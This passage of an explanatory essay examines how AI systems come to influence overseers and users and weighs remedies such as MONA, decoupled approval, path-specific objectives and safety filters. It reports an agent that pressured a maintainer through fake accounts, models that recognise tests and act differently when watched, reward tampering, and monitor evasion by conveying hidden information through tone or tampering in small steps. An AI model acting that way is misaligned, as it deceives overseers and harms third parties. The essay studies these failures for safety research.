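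An agent can also pressure the person whose approval it needs. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer wasn't supervising the model and had nothing to do with the test, but controlled whether the code got in. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

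Such problems also affect automatic supervision. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can make the monitor less informative.

### What recognising a test does to the loop

Developers also supervise models by testing them and using the results to decide what to retrain, restrict or release. If a model recognises a test, the result may show only how it behaves when it detects one. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that this undermines the evidence from tests, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

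Models have been able to tell tests from ordinary use for some time. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests.

A model may recognise a test without disclosing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from tests of unreleased models that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

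A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. For example, a model that suspected a test in almost every conversation, including real ones, might behave the same in all of them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* and distinguishes it from awareness. cheema reports that Anthropic's audit found evidence in 43% of transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether this influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

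peralice measured the effect directly in one test environment, by adding a sentence to the prompt stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the environment was obviously artificial even without the sentence.

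Awareness can also make behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think its targets are simulated.

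Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested.

If a company uses tests to decide which model to release, this uncertainty can lead it to select models that recognise tests. Suppose one model takes harmful shortcuts 5% of the time in every setting. Another does so 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If the second model recognises every test, it will look safer than the first, and the company will release the more harmful model. This selection happens in the outer loop, even though no training step rewarded either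 model for recognising tests.

### Behaving differently when watched, and changing the watcher

A model that behaves better in tests responds to being watched, but it doesn't have to change anyone. Its policy depends on whether it takes itself to be under observation:

$$\pi(a \mid \text{watched}) \neq \pi(a \mid \text{unwatched})$$

A system that influences its overseer may behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

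These problems call for different checks. If Tom's agent takes risks only while he is at lunch, his standards are still sound, and he will object if he reads the lunchtime log. If months of vague requests have taught him to approve deletions without reading them, showing him more logs won't help much, and a colleague who has never used the agent would be a better judge.

The two can also reinforce each other. An agent that behaves well whenever Tom is watching gives him good reason to trust it. As his trust grows, he watches less, so the agent spends more time unwatched, which is when it behaves worst.

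## Ways to remove the incentive and what each costs

A designer can remove a system's incentive to influence people only by breaking the connection between its reward and its effects on them. A system often needs that connection to teach people or to learn from its mistakes, so most of the remedies also make it less useful.

### Shortening the horizon

One remedy is to train with a one-step horizon. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this helps. Its agents collected apples in simulated 3D rooms. The simulator stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could also raise its score by moving a block.

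An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with its feedback, by moving blocks, in 78% of episodes. It averaged 1 point of true reward, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose feedback was out of reach. Other agents learned one step at a time, from scores for each action's long-term value. They tampered in 18% of episodes with one learning algorithm and 26% with another. These agents did not seek out the blocks, but they still moved any they came across on the way to the apples.

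In that experiment, a separate network supplied the long-term scores. A system that gets only immediate ratings has no reason to do anything that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should supply the missing foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

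where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The rewards that actually follow don't count.

Suppose a tutoring chatbot gets its immediate reward from a pupil's ratings, and a teacher supplies the approval.

| What the tutor does | Pupil's rating now | Later ratings that result | Teacher's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 5 | 2 | 0 |
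| Explains the method | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Persuades the pupil that hard questions are unfair | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole course favours the persuasion, which earns 12 points because the pupil stops expecting help with anything hard. One-step training without the teacher favours giving the answer. MONA favours explaining the method, which scores 7, compared with 5 for giving the answer and 2 for the persuasion. This works even if the teacher doesn't notice that complaining about hard questions would raise later ratings, as long as the teacher sees no value in complaining.

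Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' path criterion to prove that a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making a poor explanation sound impressive to the teacher. MONA therefore can't prevent flattery within a single reply.

### How MONA performed

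Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. Two of the settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers kept back.

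In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

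The third setting was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent could instead block a camera first, then push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Longer horizons made this more likely. But with less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A developer whose overseers have poor foresight will therefore be tempted to lengthen the horizon, which brings back the risk.

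*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the released data from a neural-network version of the grid experiment. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The approval signal in these runs was perfect, so Heath also tried approval from a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because it had barely learned the task, it hadn't had much chance to learn to cheat, so the trial gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

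The two language-model experiments are good evidence that MONA can stop a model from setting up its own later success. None of the three settings included a person whose beliefs or standards could change, so MONA is untested against that kind of influence.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by letting a frozen model make the decision and using the result as approval for the rewritten application. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to make the rewarded decision. In the tutoring example, a teacher who based approval on the pupil's later ratings would give the persuasion the highest approval.

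Overseers also learn from experience, which is normally an advantage. But if the teacher revises their standards each term based on how the tutor's own pupils rated it, those ratings affect the reward again, a few months later.

This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' method of showing raters the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice. Simulated outcomes help when raters would otherwise believe a false claim, but can also lead them to reward a plan that succeeds for reasons they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think that approval given in advance, combined with other ways of catching false claims, will be safer for systems much more capable than people. For a chatbot selling televisions, where outcomes are easy to simulate and understand, showing them to raters seems better.

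A MONA-trained system also misses good plans whose value its overseer can't foresee. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers prove that if approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the trained system will do at least as well as that expert. It could do much better with better approval.

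In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought those systems were too weak, and used for too few important tasks, to justify the loss. They recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. That judgement needs revisiting because, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

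### Judging an action the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues go beyond one-step training by separating the action that an agent carries out from the action that the overseer judges. Their method, *decoupled approval*, repeats three steps:

1. The agent chooses an action using its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently chooses a second action, the query, using the same policy.
3. The overseer scores the query, and training makes the query more or less likely according to that score.

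If $k$ is the query, $\tilde d$ the score that reaches the agent and $\alpha$ the learning rate, the update to the weights is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Suppose Tom's assistant can write him either a plain report or a flattering one. On reflection, he would give the plain report a score of 1 and the flattering one 0. But reading flattery puts him in a good mood, which adds 5 points to whatever he scores next.

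| Report that Tom scores | After reading a plain report | After reading a flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 6 |
| Flattering | 0 | 5 |

In ordinary training, Tom scores the report he has just read. He gives the plain report 1 and the flattering one 5, so training favours flattery. With decoupled approval, his mood doesn't depend on which report he is asked to score. Whatever his mood, he scores the plain report one point higher than the flattering one, so training favours the plain report.

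In the apple-collecting task, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes with one learning algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. The 6% matches the rate for the agent that could not reach its feedback and moved blocks only by accident. True reward was also slightly higher with decoupling.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the scores given to those same actions. Suppose the flattering report convinces Tom that good reports should be flattering. Reading it then adds 5 points to his score for a flattering report and nothing to his score for a plain one. If the assistant flatters him a fraction $p$ of the time, flattering reports score $5p$ on average and plain ones score 1, so training favours flattery again once $p$ exceeds 20%. Decoupled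 approval can therefore handle a passing mood better than a lasting change in Tom's standards, and it may fail with a chatbot that already flatters people often when training begins.

It also makes the overseer's job harder, because Tom has to judge actions without ever seeing their results, much as people who use a counterfactual oracle have to give up some of its answers. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards provided the scores over roughly 100 million steps. People couldn't provide nearly that many scores, and theirs would be less accurate.

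### Ignoring one causal path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let a system plan ahead but remove one route by which its actions can earn reward. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify what one wants from it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

Ordinary training values an action $a$ by all its effects, including its effect on the delicate part, $Z$. A *path-specific objective* instead assumes that $Z$ develops as it would have after some default action, $\bar a$:

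$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, Z_{a})\,] \quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$$

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective values its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the path is now clear and the objective gives it no reason to help.

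The method also works on outer loops. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had made users' interests change more. They treated those interests as delicate and changed how the outer loop scored the recommenders. One version counted clicks as if users still had their original interests, and another as if they had seen random articles. Across 100 runs, users' interests changed less than with the ordinary score, while accuracy was about the same and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping also reduced the change at first but led to more change later.

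The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so their interests kept changing even with the path-specific objective, as they did under random recommendations. An accurate recommender changed their interests faster because it repeatedly showed them the same topics, although the objective no longer rewarded it for those changes.

Removing an incentive therefore makes people safe only if the system's side effects on them are mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls *stability*. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. In its example of stability failing, the content that someone with certain views finds most interesting would also radicalise them, so a recommender could do this just by showing them interesting things.

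The method also needs an estimate of how the person would have developed after the default action. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which parts of a person to protect. The news simulation protected users' interests but let the recommender benefit from their loyalty. The recommender could therefore still gain if predictable users came back more often than unpredictable ones.

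### Choosing whose preferences count

A designer can choose which version of a person a system should serve by setting a default for how that person would have developed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice, assuming the designer knows exactly how the person's preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards moving people into states where they give higher scores |
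| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve on that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits little except inaction |
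| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Can reward clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers right | Requires a moral judgement and can still lead the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Whether serving a person's initial preferences prevents manipulation depends on when the system learns them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer trains the reward model, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep him believing, and to draw him back in if he starts to lose interest. Retraining may not help, because if Bob still believes, he will ask for more conspiracy content.

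Serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. If the assistant keeps serving his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him to live a life he no longer wants.

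The natural shifts objective resembles the penalty that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested on simulated recommenders. It lets people develop, but only in the direction they were already heading. If Derek's ambition would have lasted without the assistant, this objective also favours making him a poet.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy $\pi$ only if no version of the person considers it worse than inaction:

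$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \geq EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is one of the states of mind the person could reach, and $EU_\theta$ is the total expected value judged from that state. The system then chooses a permitted policy that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule would permit a tutor if pupils are glad of its help both before and after they understand the subject.

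Under this rule, the AI does not steer Bob towards conspiracy content, because his natural self objects to it. The rule also stops the AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise, because she objects when tired, even if she would be grateful afterwards. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or tend too far towards inaction. They note that people help one another without a complete theory of whose preferences count, and hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable compromises.

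That hope is reasonable for a personal trainer, if Diana can agree in advance to certain nudges and cancel them when she is rested. It is harder to see an equivalent for political beliefs, because people rarely ask to have their minds changed and disagree about which changes are improvements.

### Blocking outputs that lead to harm

Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter lets a system predict its effects on people but blocks outputs that could lead to serious harm. The system has its usual policy for helping the user and a *fallback policy* designed only to avoid harm. Before each output, a monitor predicts whether the fallback policy could still keep the user safe afterwards. If it couldn't, the filter replaces the output.

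To find the best fallback policy, Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game against the worst plausible user:

$$V(z^{AI}_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\ \min_{\pi^{H}}\ \min_{t \geq 0}\ \ell(z^{AI}_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the system's estimate of how far the situation is from harm, and it is negative once harm may have happened. $V$ is the lowest value $\ell$ reaches during the conversation if the system acts as well as it can and the user responds in the worst way the designer allows for. If $V$ is at least zero, the system can still keep the user safe.

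In the example of the child making food, if the child might start the microwave before reading another message, a later warning about metal bowls could come too late, so the filter changes the message to specify a microwave-safe bowl. If the child is certain to wait for the next instruction, the warning can come in a later message. Intervening as late as possible leaves the chatbot free to be useful the rest of the time.

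*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies safety filters to generative AI. It argues that guardrails for language models typically detect danger without offering a safe way to continue. For example, if a chatbot simply refused to discuss microwaves with a child, the child would have to guess.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filtered system never enters a state it regards as harmful if the monitor judges the fallback safe at the start and people behave within the predicted range. In practice, this requires several things that are hard to obtain:

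- **A definition of harm.** Some harms follow from general rules or common sense, while others, such as an allergy, depend on the person. The guarantee covers only harms that the system can recognise from its own representation of the conversation.
- **A realistic range of human behaviour.** If the range is too narrow, the filter misses what people actually do. If it is too wide, the filter blocks nearly everything.
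- **An accurate monitor.** Developers would have to train it, so they could offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters.

Filters are better suited to preventing injuries or financial ruin than to protecting someone's opinions. A filter can identify the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave much more easily than a harmful decline in a user's standards, because the system can't observe those standards directly. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count before calling the change harmful.

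A filter also leaves the original incentive in place. If developers train a system with the filter on, training can reward harmful outputs that the monitor misses. For example, Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent that had learned without it. When they used the detector to penalise tampering during training, a new agent learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. Developers could keep the filter out of training, but then it would have to stop influence that training continues to encourage.

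Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that better models of how people respond could help someone build a more manipulative system. They hope a filter would be less useful for this, because it considers every plausible response without estimating which is most likely. A company could still use the same underlying model to make those estimates.

### Restricting closed loops

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley proposes restricting the systems themselves. An open-loop system can carry out a plan, but someone else has to improve it, so people can first decide whether the improvement is a good idea. Worley compares this to nuclear weapons, where a device that launches automatically is more dangerous than one that leaves the final decision to a person.

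Worley's proposal would restrict AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that involves people. This would likely mean a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AI systems. Worley doesn't expect this to eliminate catastrophic risk, but guesses that it might make people 20% safer.

One commenter replied that closed-loop AI is already common. Factories have used neural networks in feedback controllers since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and advanced heating systems also adjust to the results of their actions. Engineers limit how fast and how far these controllers may change what they control. The commenter suggested that any rules should start from how engineers have already handled such risks.

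Another commenter called the proposal a non-starter because its safety comes mainly from making AI less capable. Worley replied that most AI safety policies do this, and that a government might choose to accept the loss. This is a fair answer if the aim is to slow dangerous self-improvement, but the loss would be large. A strict rule applied to ordinary products would prohibit much of what makes a personal agent useful, including its ability to learn how its user likes to work.

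The proposal is also a poorly targeted way to prevent influence on users. OpenAI's staff trained the flattering version of GPT-4o, tested it and chose to release it, so a rule that requires people in the training process would have allowed it. The rule would also allow a frozen recommender that had learned from simulated users how to change people's tastes. But it could restrict a program that improves its own code by running tests, even if the program never interacts with people.

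A narrower rule could depend on what feedback the system receives. In the same discussion, a commenter described a chatbot that would break its answers into factual claims, check them against trusted sources and train itself on the corrections. This loop wouldn't reward the chatbot for pleasing anyone, but a false claim that passed the check would enter training and become hard to remove.

Developers could also limit how fast a model changes, as engineers do, for instance by capping how much one round of user ratings can change it. A cap would give developers more time to notice a problem like GPT-4o's flattery. But if every round still favoured flattery, the model would eventually become just as flattering.

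### What a system can do when it sees its effects

A tutor that can't tell whether a pupil understood may repeat an explanation that has already failed. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Much ordinary care also aims to influence people for their benefit. A chatbot that advises someone with insomnia should ask how they slept, because advice that helps most people may make this person's insomnia worse.

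Feedback also exposes harm that developers didn't foresee, as when users complained that GPT-4o was flattering them. A safety filter needs feedback too, for example to track what a child in a kitchen is doing.

A system can use what it observes about a person without being rewarded based on that person's reactions. For example, an AI maths tutor could use the pupil's last answer to choose the next exercise, while its training reward came from an exam marked by someone who had never used the tutor. The tutor would still have an incentive to change what the pupil knows, which is its job, but none to make the pupil easier to please, unless that also raised the exam mark.

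Training the tutor on exam results would require many more pupils than training it on instant ratings, because the results arrive months later and depend on much besides the tutor. The tutor could also raise marks by drilling pupils on the questions most likely to come up, so examiners would have to keep changing the questions.
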